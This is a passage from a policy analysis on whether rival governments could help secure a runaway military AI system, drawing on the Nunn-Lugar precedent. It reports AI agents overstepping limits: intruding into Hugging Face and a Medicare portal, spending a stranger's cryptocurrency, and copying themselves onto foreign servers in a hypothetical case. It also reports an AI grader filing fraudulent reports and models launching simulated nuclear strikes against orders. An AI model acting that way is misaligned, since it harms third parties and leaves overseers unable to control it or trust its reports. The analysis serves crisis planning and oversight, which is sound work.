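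The consent also has to come from whoever holds the weapons, because a government that has lost control of them can invite foreigners in but cannot promise to hand them over. Assad's opponents could not have handed over chemicals that his army was guarding, even though many governments had stopped treating him as Syria's legitimate ruler. In Ukraine in 1992, the defense ministry shipped tactical warheads to Russia without asking the civilian leadership.

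The host country has to keep consenting until the work is done. Albania had to consent for about three years and Syria for less than one. Russia had to consent for more than two decades, through several changes in its finances and its view of the United States. Russia's withdrawal did not undo the destruction of missiles, but locks and alarms still needed maintenance that Americans could no longer provide or check.

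### The program today

The program now has about half the budget it had when Russia was leaving. It received $581.5 million in fiscal 2014 and $282.8 million in fiscal 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service and the Defense Department's *FY2027 Security Cooperation Justification Book*. The administration has asked for $221.3 million for fiscal 2027, 22 percent less than in 2026. It says it wants allies and partners to carry more of the burden.

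Most of the current work consists of training and equipping other countries to prevent thefts, smuggling and outbreaks. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *FY 2025 Agency Financial Report* (2025) gives the number of partner countries for four of its five lines of work:

| Line of work | Partner countries | Example from fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological threats | 25 | Renovated a high-security animal disease laboratory in Thailand |
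| Smuggling and border control | 16 | Trained 32 Moldovan border officers to detect radiation |
| Chemical security | 9 | Trained 20 Moroccan forensic staff to identify biological toxins |
| Nuclear security | 6 | Finished a garage for emergency vehicles at Kazakhstan's old nuclear test site |

These projects are much smaller than cutting up submarines. Their results are also harder to measure than the number of missiles destroyed, because a trained border officer may never meet a smuggler. The agency also sent evaluators to Cameroon and Vietnam to check that recipients could account for the aid and were using it properly, as its audit teams once did in Russia.

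Some contact with Russia continues outside the program. The agency's arms control inspectors still work under an agreement meant to keep Russia's plutonium production reactors shut, and the agency reports completing inspections and escort duties under it during the year.

The fifth line of work is eliminating missiles and other delivery systems, once the program's main business. Its one listed achievement for 2025 was disposing of a million pounds of sodium perchlorate, an ingredient of missile fuel. A partner country had seized the chemical before an unnamed adversary could use it to build several ballistic missiles. The disposal went ahead without the adversary's agreement because the partner had the chemical and could hand it over.

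## How far does a runaway military AI system resemble an insecure arsenal?

No military is publicly known to have lost control of an AI system and been unable to stop it, so comparing such a system with the Soviet arsenal of 1991 is an analogy. The Soviet case is much better documented, with a record of more than twenty years of contracts, inspections and disputes, whereas the AI case rests on some incidents with civilian systems in 2026, a few simulations and a good deal of argument.

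The Soviet arsenal was dangerous because of what people might do with it, since a warhead in a badly guarded depot stayed there until someone moved it. A military AI system could be insecure in the same way if a thief or a foreign spy copied it. Loss of control is a different problem, in which the system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot promptly stop or correct it. Guards and fences do little about this because the system is already running inside the guarded site.

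### What there would be to secure

An advanced AI model runs on specialized chips, which companies and governments install by the thousand in data centers. The model is a very large file of numbers called weights. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run it. To affect anything outside the data center, the model also needs network links, and in a military system some of those links lead to command posts and weapons.

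Armed forces are already building such links. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes an American strategy for connecting sensors, commanders and weapons across all the services. The strategy uses AI mainly to sort incoming information so that commanders can decide faster. One of its five lines of effort is to bring in nuclear command and control, and an extended version includes allies. Defense contractors also offer software that assigns tasks to drones and proposes ways to strike a target. Several of these contractors have partnered with leading AI companies, so a military system may well run on a model that a private company built.

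In an emergency, the owner could cut the power to a data center or disconnect it from the network. Either step might also leave the owner's commanders unable to see what was happening, perhaps while a rival was watching. Someone would have to ground the connected weapons or return them to human control. The model's weights would probably take longest to secure, since there could be backups, test versions at other sites and a copy at the company that trained it.

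### The civilian incidents of 2026

The nearest evidence comes from AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks by using computers themselves. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were taking a hacking test with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public models have. They accessed the internet and worked together, both without permission, and ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers while looking for answers to the test. Nobody had told them to do this, and OpenAI called it a "warning shot."

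Anthropic admitted to incidents similar to OpenAI's, and both later said that their agents had done more than the companies first reported, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's agents had reached a dozen more outside websites.

OpenAI also searched its records for other cases and had published 19 by mid-October. Most were from May or June, as Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reported. In one, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. In another, an agent made a payment from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet to complete its task. The delays were long:

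| Incident | When it happened | When OpenAI found it | When OpenAI told others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | From July 11 | July 19–20 | By July 21 |
| Australian Medicare portal | June 19 | By August 12 | September 10 |
| Cryptocurrency payment | June 26 | September | Mid-October |

The Medicare case shows how slowly such news can reach a government. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. OpenAI had documented the breach by August 12, after reviewing billions of test and training runs, but did not write to the responsible agency for another four weeks. It then emailed an address meant for public tips, and nobody at the agency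 noticed the message for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email and three months after the breach.

OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable," according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). His government plans a regulator that could penalize AI companies that fail to report cybersecurity incidents rapidly.

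None of these agents belonged to a military or controlled a weapon. They also do not quite meet the definition of loss of control, because they had gone unnoticed but were not unstoppable. OpenAI began shutting down the July test on the day its alarm went off, and later quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now runs a research center at Georgetown University, still calls the Hugging Face attack "by far the most visceral evidence we have so far" of what losing control could look like. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington research institute, quotes her.

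The public record of AI agent incidents depends heavily on what companies choose to publish. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalog that runs to the spring of 2026, found 24 incidents in public sources, 21 from Anthropic's reports on its own models and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed in the United States so far would not have covered the OpenAI incidents. Militaries may isolate their systems better than OpenAI did, but they are much less likely to disclose their failures.

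Simulations give weaker evidence about military decisions. Fujimoto and Benz describe experiments in which AI models played national leaders. All five models in one study tended to escalate conflicts, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. In a later study of 12 models, some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. The models are now old, and they were playing a text-based game. The results are a reason to test military systems carefully, but they do not show how a real one would behave.

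### Chips can be counted, but weights can be copied

Chips and data centers are the part of a military AI system that most resembles missiles and silos. They are physical and expensive, and they mostly stay in one place. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, note that training the most advanced models takes many thousands of chips, which makes such projects fairly visible to other countries, but they warn that this could change.

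Chips are harder to find than uranium because they are not radioactive. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) takes this point from Sastry and colleagues, who favor controlling chips but acknowledge the limits of the comparison. Baker, whose work Hatz also reviews, is more hopeful and thinks governments could make an AI treaty about as manageable to verify as a nuclear one if they concentrated on hardware and developed the methods in advance.

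Counting chips would not show what they were being used for, because the same data center can plan air strikes and forecast the weather, whereas a missile silo has one purpose. Nuclear technology also has both civilian and military uses, but the line between them is fairly sharp, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024). A country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium. AI has no such line, so a data center is more like the fermenters in a Soviet vaccine plant than like a missile silo.

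Inspectors would also struggle to tell a dangerous model from a safe one. Fujimoto and Benz recall that the Soviet Union had two missiles that looked identical from outside, only one of which was banned by treaty. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. No instrument can do the same for model weights. Fujimoto and Benz do not think the methods for studying what goes on inside a model are mature enough to produce evidence that all experts would accept.

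Weights differ from warheads mainly in that they can be copied. A careful count will reveal that a warhead has been stolen, but not that a file has been copied, because the original is still there. Dick Cheney worried in 1991 about the 1 percent of Soviet warheads that might escape control. Securing 99 out of 100 copies of a model's weights could leave the whole danger in place, because the last copy can do everything the others could and can produce more.

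Pathogens are a closer parallel to a runaway AI system than nuclear weapons are, because both can multiply. Sastry and colleagues think that releasing trained weights has no direct nuclear counterpart and could undermine hardware controls. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) also contrasts fission, which needs rare materials and complex plants, with AI models, which spread cheaply once someone releases the weights.

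But a large model's weights are useless without powerful chips and the electricity to run them, whereas bacteria can grow in a flask of broth. Whoever controls the chips can therefore limit what a stolen copy does, though this control weakens as chips become cheaper and more common. It is also weaker for running a model than for training one, because running a single copy takes far fewer chips.

Know-how is even harder to secure. Barnett and Scher treat securing model weights and securing algorithmic secrets, the methods for building the models, as separate problems. An engineer who knows the methods can take them to another employer without copying a file. Paying Soviet weapons scientists to stay in their country made sense when they were going without salaries, but AI researchers don't have that problem. Ord, whose history of the Manhattan Project Hatz reviews, shows that Soviet spies got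 through the security at Los Alamos. He expects that important AI ideas would leak even from a project guarded that well.

### Thirty days' notice and an emergency measured in hours

The Nunn-Lugar program gave 30 days' notice before an audit, and its contractors took about six weeks to demolish a silo. Those intervals were acceptable because an intercontinental missile in Ukraine would stay where it was in the meantime. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents went from controlling one Hugging Face server to controlling several groups of servers within about a day. If a foreign team had given 30 days' notice when OpenAI's alarm went off on July 19, it could have arrived on August 18, after OpenAI had been working on its response for a month.

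The delay before anyone raised the alarm was longer than the attack. In late May a team at OpenAI had seen agents getting onto the internet and exchanging messages when they should not have. The managers who dealt with a related security problem on July 5 did not understand how serious this was, and had the damaged system repaired and the tests restarted. A faster emergency team would not have helped in June, because nobody in charge thought there was an emergency.

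Thefts of Soviet fissile material could go unnoticed too, but the thief still had to find a buyer or build a bomb, which gave investigators some time. An AI system that already has access to a network or a weapon can do harm before anyone starts investigating. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* concludes that AI governance must operate at "software speed." In 2025, Barnett and Scher still listed a suitable emergency plan for companies and governments as an open research question.

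A runaway system could also look like a deliberate attack, whereas the theft of a Soviet warhead from a depot, though very dangerous, would not have looked to Washington like the start of a war. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had broken into its systems, but OpenAI did not connect the intrusion to its own agents until July 20, even though both are private companies that had every reason to cooperate. If the victim had been a military network, its commanders might have spent those four days assuming that a rival government had ordered the intrusion. That government could not have corrected them, because it would not yet have known that its own system was responsible.

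### Who owns it, and do they want to keep it?

In early 1992 it was unclear which of the new states owned the Soviet warheads, but every claimant was a government. With a military AI system, a private company might own the weights, another might run the data center, and a contractor might maintain the software that connects the model to weapons. A defense ministry that asked for outside help might not have the right to share the files its helpers needed to see, or know how many copies of them existed.

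The owner would also probably want the system back. Nunn-Lugar projects went most smoothly when the owner was glad to be rid of the material, such as the uranium that Kazakhstan gave up in Project Sapphire or Albania's forgotten mustard agent. A military AI system in active use is more like the warheads that Russia meant to keep, which the United States found much harder to help protect.

The AI companies' actions after July support this comparison. OpenAI and Anthropic paused training on their new models but largely restarted it once they had strengthened their safeguards, according to the Center for American Progress. They wanted to repair their systems and continue. The American and Chinese governments, which both aim to lead the world in AI, would probably want to do the same with a valuable military system.

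On the other hand, a government with a runaway system would be in more of a hurry than one with a poorly secured arsenal. Russia's warhead directorate could insist for years that its weapons were secure, and nothing happened to prove it wrong. A government whose drones were ignoring orders could hardly claim to be in control of them. For a few hours or days it might accept help that it would otherwise refuse, and it might become secretive again once the danger had passed.

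### Does the system fight back?

Unlike plutonium behind a better lock, OpenAI's agents in effect reacted to new barriers. The company finished a repair on July 8, and agents were back on the internet the same day.

The agents were stuck on a very hard test and seem to have been trying to pass it, not to defend themselves. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and nearly all the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Many agents already had the answer they needed but kept attacking Hugging Face because they misunderstood how the test was scored. To the people trying to contain it, however, an agent determined to finish a task can look much like one trying to escape.

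When an American contractor put an alarm on a Russian warehouse, the main worry afterwards was whether anyone would maintain it. But a repair to a runaway AI system's controls has to withstand the system's later attempts to get around them, and the people making the repair may not know what those attempts will be. They would have to keep watching the system after the repair seemed finished, or turn it off.

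Monitoring is also harder when AI does part of it. OpenAI uses some models to grade the work of others. In the most recent of its 19 cases, on October 6, one of these graders tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings. American auditors who relied on photographs from Russia's warhead depots had to consider whether the photographer was deceiving them, but not whether the camera would alter the pictures on its own.

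### What scholars make of the nuclear analogy

Comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons are common, and Hatz reviewed 43 studies that use them. Many draw on the 1940s, when governments briefly discussed international control of atomic energy. Others draw on deterrence, arms control treaties, the International Atomic Energy Agency or the regulation of nuclear power stations.

Fujimoto and Benz defend the nuclear precedent because the stakes are comparable, AI researchers already know its basic ideas, and it offers the longest record of hostile superpowers reaching agreements they could verify. They also accept three differences that Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison pointed out in 2023: governments built nuclear weapons while private companies lead in AI, nuclear weapons are physical and need large plants while AI is digital, and AI changes so fast that negotiations may be out of date before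 they finish. Critics in Hatz's review add that AI is a general-purpose technology, not a type of weapon, and that governments disagree about its dangers in a way they did not after Hiroshima.

Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful without being close. She argues that it can give people a vocabulary, make bold proposals easier to discuss, and warn them against nuclear policies by showing why they would fail for AI. This is reasonable, but it makes the analogy almost impossible to refute, since both similarities and differences count in its favor. A stricter test is whether the comparison would change anyone's plans. The Nunn-Lugar record passes that test for chips and buildings, where it suggests counting the equipment and paying for results that an inspector can see. For model weights, the missile projects would mislead a planner, who would do better to study the program's troubles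 with germs and scientists.

Other scholars in the review are cautious about drawing lessons from history. Zaidi and Dafoe note that there has been only one nuclear age, and Ord notes that nobody can rerun it to see what would have happened otherwise. The Nunn-Lugar program is also a single case that nobody can rerun, and it began in unusual months, when a superpower was falling apart and asking for help.

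Ding's study, the closest in the review to this case, examined when the United States shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, and when it failed to. He found that the complexity of the technology and the trust between the two sides mattered most. Countries can share simple devices without much discussion, but for complex ones their engineers have to work closely together, and each side risks exposing its secrets. The Nunn-Lugar program followed this pattern. Armored blankets for warheads reached Moscow within weeks of the 1992 agreement, while security systems for the depots took more than a decade. A model's weights and the software around them are at the complex end of that range, and an emergency would leave very little time to build trust.

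## On what terms could a rival help secure military AI infrastructure?

In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of the permissive action link, a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from going off unless someone enters the right code. Washington had a selfish reason for sharing it, since a Soviet officer who fired without orders could start a war as easily as an American one.

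The lock is one of the cases in *Keep Your Enemies Safer*, Jeffrey Ding's 2024 study of nuclear safety sharing. Ding examined why the United States helped in only some cases, though it had reason to want its rivals' weapons locked in all of them. The early locks were simple enough for Americans to explain from a distance, without seeing a Soviet warhead or revealing much about their own. Complex systems require the two sides' engineers to work together, because part of the job can only be learned by doing it. American and Russian specialists built the trust for this after the Cold War, through years of joint work on guarding and counting nuclear material.

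American specialists had much less earlier contact with their counterparts in China and Pakistan. American and Chinese weapons laboratories had exchanged visits for only a few years when accusations of Chinese spying ended the contacts. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from an American research institute, concludes that the lack of earlier contact impeded cooperation with both countries, although circumstances otherwise tended to favor it. By the 1990s the best locks also sat deep inside the weapon, so an engineer could hardly explain how to fit one without discussing the weapon's design. American officials also feared that better locks would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons closer to readiness, which might have increased the overall danger.

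A few cases with the same donor cannot prove a rule, and familiarity was not the only difference between Russia and China, since Russia was also short of money. But the Russian navy's insistence on working with the same four Americans fits Ding's explanation well.

If he is right, the United States and China are in a poor position to give each other hands-on help with anything secret. Ten years ago they jointly opened a nuclear security center outside Beijing. Rivalry has since derailed official contacts on nuclear security, according to NTI, although experts from both countries still met at the center in July 2026.

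### Which AI safety work can rivals share?

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) assesses four areas of AI safety research for the risks of rivals working on them together. Such work could make AI more powerful everywhere, help one side catch up, reveal secrets, or give a partner the chance to plant a backdoor (a hidden way into a system).

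Written protocols and verification methods looked less risky than shared infrastructure and joint evaluations. A protocol mostly records what both sides already know. For example, it could define an AI incident and specify whom to notify and what to tell them. Verification confirms a claim that someone has already made, such as the number of chips in a data center. An inspector might still learn about the building's security, and a partner who helped design the method could build in a way to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification methods in the open and paying outsiders who find flaws.

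Evaluations are more sensitive because testers try to get the best possible performance from a model, and their techniques can also make it more useful to its owner. Joint tests may require giving a partner privileged access to the model. A foreign team trying to find out why a military model was disobeying orders would be doing this kind of work quickly and on a secret system. Jointly testing the software that monitors and controls a model is less dangerous. Rivals could therefore compare alarms and shutdown methods in quiet times without giving each other access to their models.

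RAND is more cautious and thinks it may be safer to avoid technical cooperation altogether and talk instead about incident reporting and risk management. Its main reason is that many safety techniques have other uses. A test of whether a model can hack computers can also help train it to hack. Research into how models work internally has inspired more efficient designs, which would help Chinese companies that cannot buy the best chips. RAND also warns that better safety measures could speed up China's military use of AI by making it willing to deploy systems that are still unreliable.

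RAND concedes that Chinese researchers would probably discover most of the same methods themselves, but argues that even a few months' lead could matter. It thinks the United States could learn from China about incident reporting, since all three of the Chinese AI regulations then in force required some form of it.

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, would go a little further than RAND. They recommend a modest exchange of technical best practices on problems such as cybersecurity and unreliable AI, but would not negotiate over export controls or access to American models. Their disagreement with RAND is fairly narrow, because neither proposal would involve handing over a model or letting the other side's engineers examine one.

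RAND's advice treats the United States as the country with the technical secrets, but in July 2026 a Chinese model helped Hugging Face investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with a leading American model, but the model's safety guardrails blocked the work, according to TechNode (2026). The filters could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one. Hugging Face then turned to GLM-5.2, whose weights Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) had made public. It ran the model on its own hardware, which kept the sensitive records inside the company, as InfoQ (2026) explains.

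The model was mainly useful for working out what had happened, though some accounts exaggerate its role. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, credits it with helping to contain the agent, and AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) says it helped to "rein in" the agent. Still, a company in one country used a rival country's technology in an AI emergency without showing the rival anything. This was possible because the tool was already public and needed no Chinese staff to run it, much as the early weapon locks needed no American staff.

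### A ladder of help

In an emergency, the host is the government whose military AI system is out of control, and the helper is its rival. The help could range from listening to a warning to sending engineers into the host's data center. No two governments are publicly known to have agreed on such a scheme, so this list is a proposal, ordered from least to most intrusive.

| Form of help | What the helper learns | What the host exposes | What they must agree on beforehand |
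|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving a warning | That a system is out of control, and roughly what it can reach | A moment of weakness | Who answers the call, and what counts as an incident |
| Restraint | Which forces or networks to leave alone | A gap in its defenses | How long restraint lasts, and when self-defense overrides it |
| Exchanging information on the system's behavior | How the system communicates and breaks into computers | Its methods and the security flaws it uses | A standard format, and limits on using the information |
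| Action on the helper's own networks and chips | Where copies are running | Possibly the model weights | Who can order a shutdown, and what happens to the copies |
| Remote advice | How the host built and monitors the system | Logs, software and its engineers' weak points | Named experts, a secure line, and liability for bad advice |
| Staff on site | The building, equipment, routines and people | Anything within the visitors' reach | Entry, immunity, escorts and closed areas |

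Warning a rival reveals very little, but it may prevent the worst outcome. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes a scenario that experts from an unofficial US-China dialogue considered in September 2026, in which an AI system interferes with a nuclear command network. The experts thought Washington or Beijing might have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked.

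Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, ran an exercise that shows how much depends on that decision. In four sessions, participants playing the president's senior security advisers responded to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or the agents. A call from the system's owner could tell them what they most needed to know, which was who or what was behind the attack.

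The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on something similar in 1971. Under the Accidents Measures Agreement, each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unauthorized incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation and a risk of war. The owner of the weapon also had to try to make it harmless. Ruhl's *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (2024), published by Lawfare, takes this as a model for AI. Elmgren and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* would limit such calls to technical facts and exclude arguments about blame. That should make it easier for a government to call before it fully understands what went wrong. According to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis* (2026), American officials announced plans for an incident channel with China in September 2026, and it could carry these messages.

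Restraint means the helper does not retaliate, probe the failing system or move its own forces into the gap. It takes no technical skill and reveals none of the helper's secrets. But the helper has to believe the warning, and its commanders have to accept a risk based on what a rival tells them.

Both sides may have to share information about the system's behavior. In July, Hugging Face had records of the intrusion, but only OpenAI could say whose agents were responsible, according to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*. Hugging Face's chief executive later praised OpenAI for helping investigate and repair the damage, Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports. If an American military system broke into Chinese computers, Chinese technicians might likewise know more about its latest actions than its American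 operators did.

The helper can do the most by acting on its own territory. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) argues that responders should first contain a runaway system by cutting off what it depends on, such as data centers, networks and power. If the system spreads across borders, governments must either coordinate or violate each other's sovereignty. Chinese officials can order a Chinese data center to switch off its servers within minutes, while an American attempt to shut them down from outside would look like an attack.

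Gruetzemacher distinguishes between accidents and systems that resist. For accidents he recommends circuit breakers, automatic cutoffs that people can quickly reset, like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. For systems that resist, he recommends step-by-step escalation. In both cases the responders have to remove the threat before they lift the restrictions, because a system that resists may have left dormant copies on other machines. If the host reconnects its networks while the helper is still searching, the incident may start again, so the two need to agree on who decides when it is over.

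*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a hypothetical future in which governments shut down a dangerous system and delete all its copies. Each government could search its own data centers, but it could not prove to the others that it had kept no copy.

Remote advice is useful if it is general, such as a tested order for disconnecting a data center's links. Specific advice requires the host to describe its system, and the more it describes, the closer the work comes to the joint evaluations that Bucknall and colleagues consider risky. Visiting staff would see even more, and they would probably arrive too late unless they were already in the country. They make more sense weeks later than on the first day, since the two sides might then want to examine damaged equipment together.

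### Adapting the Nunn-Lugar terms

Neither Washington nor Beijing would accept the 1992 liability clause, which protected the helper even if it caused harm deliberately, for work on a military computer system. A fairer rule would protect a helper that acts in good faith, for example if it blocks a network to stop a runaway system and cuts off a hospital by mistake. Like the 2013 agreement with Russia, the rule would not protect a helper that caused harm deliberately. Intent would be hard to prove, because a backdoor can look like an ordinary programming error. Both sides would have to keep unaltered records of every command and file they exchanged, so that investigators could examine them.

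The Nunn-Lugar limits on permitted use applied to the recipient. In an AI emergency, such limits would mainly apply to the helper, who could use the host's information only to stop the incident and could not pass it to other countries without consent. Compliance would be harder to check than it was under Nunn-Lugar, when American auditors could count equipment such as cranes, because nobody can verify that an engineer has forgotten how a system works. The host should therefore assume that the helper will keep everything it learns, and share only information it could accept the helper keeping. The limit on use would still give the host grounds for complaint if the information were used in a weapon.

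Payment is simpler because neither country needs the other's money. Each government could pay for what happens on its own territory, so neither would be treated as a needy recipient, a role Russian officials came to resent. A private cloud company that switches off thousands of chips, however, loses income and may break contracts with its customers, so it will want to know in advance who will compensate it. The host could reasonably pay, since its system caused the loss. A fixed rate for each hour of shutdown would avoid negotiations during a crisis and, like the program's fixed-price contracts, would not require foreign auditors to inspect the company's accounts.

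The helper would also want to confirm that the host had shut its system down. Russian officers once photographed American equipment in warhead depots that Americans could not enter, with an identifier in each picture. For AI, the host might film the disconnected machines next to a random code the helper had sent minutes earlier. The camera should have no network connection, so the system could not alter the film. The code would show that the film was new, but not that these were the right machines or the only ones.

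A power meter could add some evidence, since a data center full of working chips uses far more electricity than an idle one. Bucknall and colleagues mention a useful precedent, the Open Skies Treaty, which lets countries fly over each other's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. A meter could similarly report total power every few minutes without revealing what any group of chips was doing. But it would not detect a single copy running on a few chips elsewhere. The helper would get its best evidence by watching its own networks to see whether the intrusions had stopped.

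### A hypothetical day in the South China Sea

The following hypothetical case builds on a situation that Ruhl imagined, in which an autonomous U.S. military system malfunctions in the South China Sea. It assumes that the United States and China have already agreed on the four least intrusive forms of help. An AI system in Hawaii directs 40 unarmed American drone boats, and each boat also carries a smaller model that can steer it without a link to shore.

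- Hour 0: The boats ignore an order to return. Their operators suspect Chinese jamming.
- Hour 1: The operators cut the link from Hawaii, but the boats continue on their own. Logs show that the main system has used stolen passwords to copy itself onto servers in southern China, apparently to get more computing power for its mission.
- Hour 2: The American contact point calls its Chinese counterpart. The caller gives the boats' number, positions and speed, and explains that they are unarmed and that nobody ordered what they or the main system are doing. The caller does not describe the model.
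- Hour 3: China agrees to keep its ships ten nautical miles from the boats for twelve hours. It reserves the right to stop any boat that enters its territorial waters or approaches one of its ships.
- Hour 4: The Americans send the network addresses that the system has used, along with digital fingerprints of its files. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file. Technicians can search for the file with it but cannot rebuild the model from it.
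- Hour 6: Chinese companies find copies in two data centers, disconnect the servers and turn them off. The agreement requires China to seal the disks.
- Hour 10: American crews board the last of the boats and shut them down.
- Hour 12: China sends a random code. Technicians in Hawaii film it beside the disconnected machines.
- Hour 36: Chinese monitors have seen no new activity for a day. The companies begin to reconnect their other servers in stages, and they keep searching for dormant copies.

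The Americans have taken a serious loss, even though no Chinese engineer has entered an American building and they have not explained how their model works. China had a copy of the model by hour 6, and the Americans cannot check whether someone read the disks before sealing them. The files were in China before anyone called, but Chinese officials learned from the call where to look. If an American commander kept quiet and hoped that nobody noticed, the system would keep running in Chinese data centers, and Chinese technicians who found it would probably take it for an American attack.

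The search could also miss a copy of the system's weights if the system had changed even one number in it, because the fingerprint would no longer match. The technicians would therefore need to look for suspicious behavior as well.

Without an agreement, the two militaries could try their existing telephone link, but calls require 48 hours' notice, according to Elmgren and Koh. If the Americans had asked for a call at hour 2, they would have spoken at hour 50. An embassy could pass on a message sooner, but the people who received it might not understand it. Xiao, deputy director of a security research center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, points out that the knowledge of advanced AI is mostly in companies and universities, while the authority to handle a crisis is in government. Xiao suggests starting with designated emergency contact points in the relevant agencies.

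The timetable is optimistic about how quickly the Americans would understand the problem. In it, they find the stolen passwords within an hour, but OpenAI took days to recognize its own agents' work at Hugging Face.

### Spying and sabotage

A government that let in a rival's engineers during an emergency would give them access to its most secret computers when its own staff were too busy to watch closely. The engineers could copy files or leave a backdoor. Even a remote adviser could recommend that the host disconnect a network it needed for its defense.

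The United States and China already distrust each other's AI models. Xiao reports that American officials have considered extra security reviews of Chinese models, and that China's vulnerability database listed what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude. The Chinese company Alibaba then banned its staff from using Claude. A country that distrusts its rival's office software is very unlikely to let the rival's engineers repair a military system.

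This objection is convincing against staff on site and detailed remote advice. Escorts and sealed equipment would reduce the danger, but they would also slow the work, and the United States and China lack the years of joint practice that made the Russian navy comfortable with its American visitors. The objection is much weaker against the other four forms of help, because in those the host chooses what to send and the helper acts only on its own territory.

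The helper has secrets to protect too. If China told the Americans exactly which radio signals the boats were sending, it would reveal how well it could listen to the American navy. Both sides would probably share less than they knew. A standard form with a short list of required facts would give them less to argue about.

### False alarms and false excuses

Operators will sometimes report a loss of control that turns out to be a broken antenna. A mistaken warning does little harm, particularly if the two contact points talk regularly about minor matters, so that a call is not alarming in itself. But mistakenly shutting down a large data center is very expensive, so the response should start with quickly reversible steps and escalate as the evidence gets stronger.

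Deliberate lies are more dangerous, because a government could attack its rival's networks and then blame a runaway system, hoping that the promised restraint would delay retaliation. A warning should therefore not oblige the helper to give up self-defense, and any restraint should expire after a few hours unless the helper renews it.

The host can make its story more believable by doing something that would spoil a real attack. In the hypothetical case, the Americans hand over the addresses and fingerprints that let China find the intruder and shut it out. An attacker who wanted to stay in those networks would not do that. The handover is better evidence than a diplomatic assurance, though it is not proof, because a clever attacker might sacrifice one operation to protect another.

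### Would a promise of help make governments careless?

A government that expects its rival to hold back after an accident may take more risks with its own systems. This concern is similar to the earlier one about Pakistan's locks and to RAND's worry about seatbelts and brakes.

The danger that help will encourage a military to take more risks is probably greater with lasting improvements in safety than with emergency help. Better controls make a system more attractive to use every day. Emergency help comes only after a failure, and to get it the host must admit to its chief rival that it cannot control its own weapons, and perhaps lose a secret model. Few defense ministries would take less care because they could get such help.

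The helper's promise of restraint is more likely to weaken the host's caution, because the host would face milder consequences for an accident that frightens the helper but does little damage. The agreement could restore some of those consequences by requiring the host to pay for shutdowns on the helper's side and to explain the accident in writing within, say, 30 days. It could also let the helper refuse to renew its promise after a second accident with the same system.

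## Would the United States and China agree to such help today?

The United States and China have agreed to warn each other of serious AI incidents, but neither has offered to help the other regain control of a failing system. By early December 2026 there was no public sign that the channel for these warnings had opened.

### What the governments have agreed

| Date | What they agreed | Where it appears |
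|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Humans will keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Statements by Presidents Biden and Xi |
| May 2026 | The governments will hold talks on AI | Announcements by both sides after the Beijing summit |
| September 2026 | An AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Both governments' lists of results from the Washington summit |
| November 2026 | AI needs some guardrails | President Trump's remarks on the Shenzhen summit |
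| November 2026 | Humans will take part in military decisions that use AI | An American official's television interview |

The nuclear promise of 2024 required little of either side. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that it was not a formal agreement. Each government already wanted to keep humans in charge, and the diplomats negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. The promise also covers only the decision to use a nuclear weapon. Lora Saalman, a researcher at a Stockholm peace institute whom AsiaOne cites, sees signs that both countries are building AI more deeply into the systems around that decision. A fault in software that sorts missile warnings could mislead the people who decide without breaking the promise.

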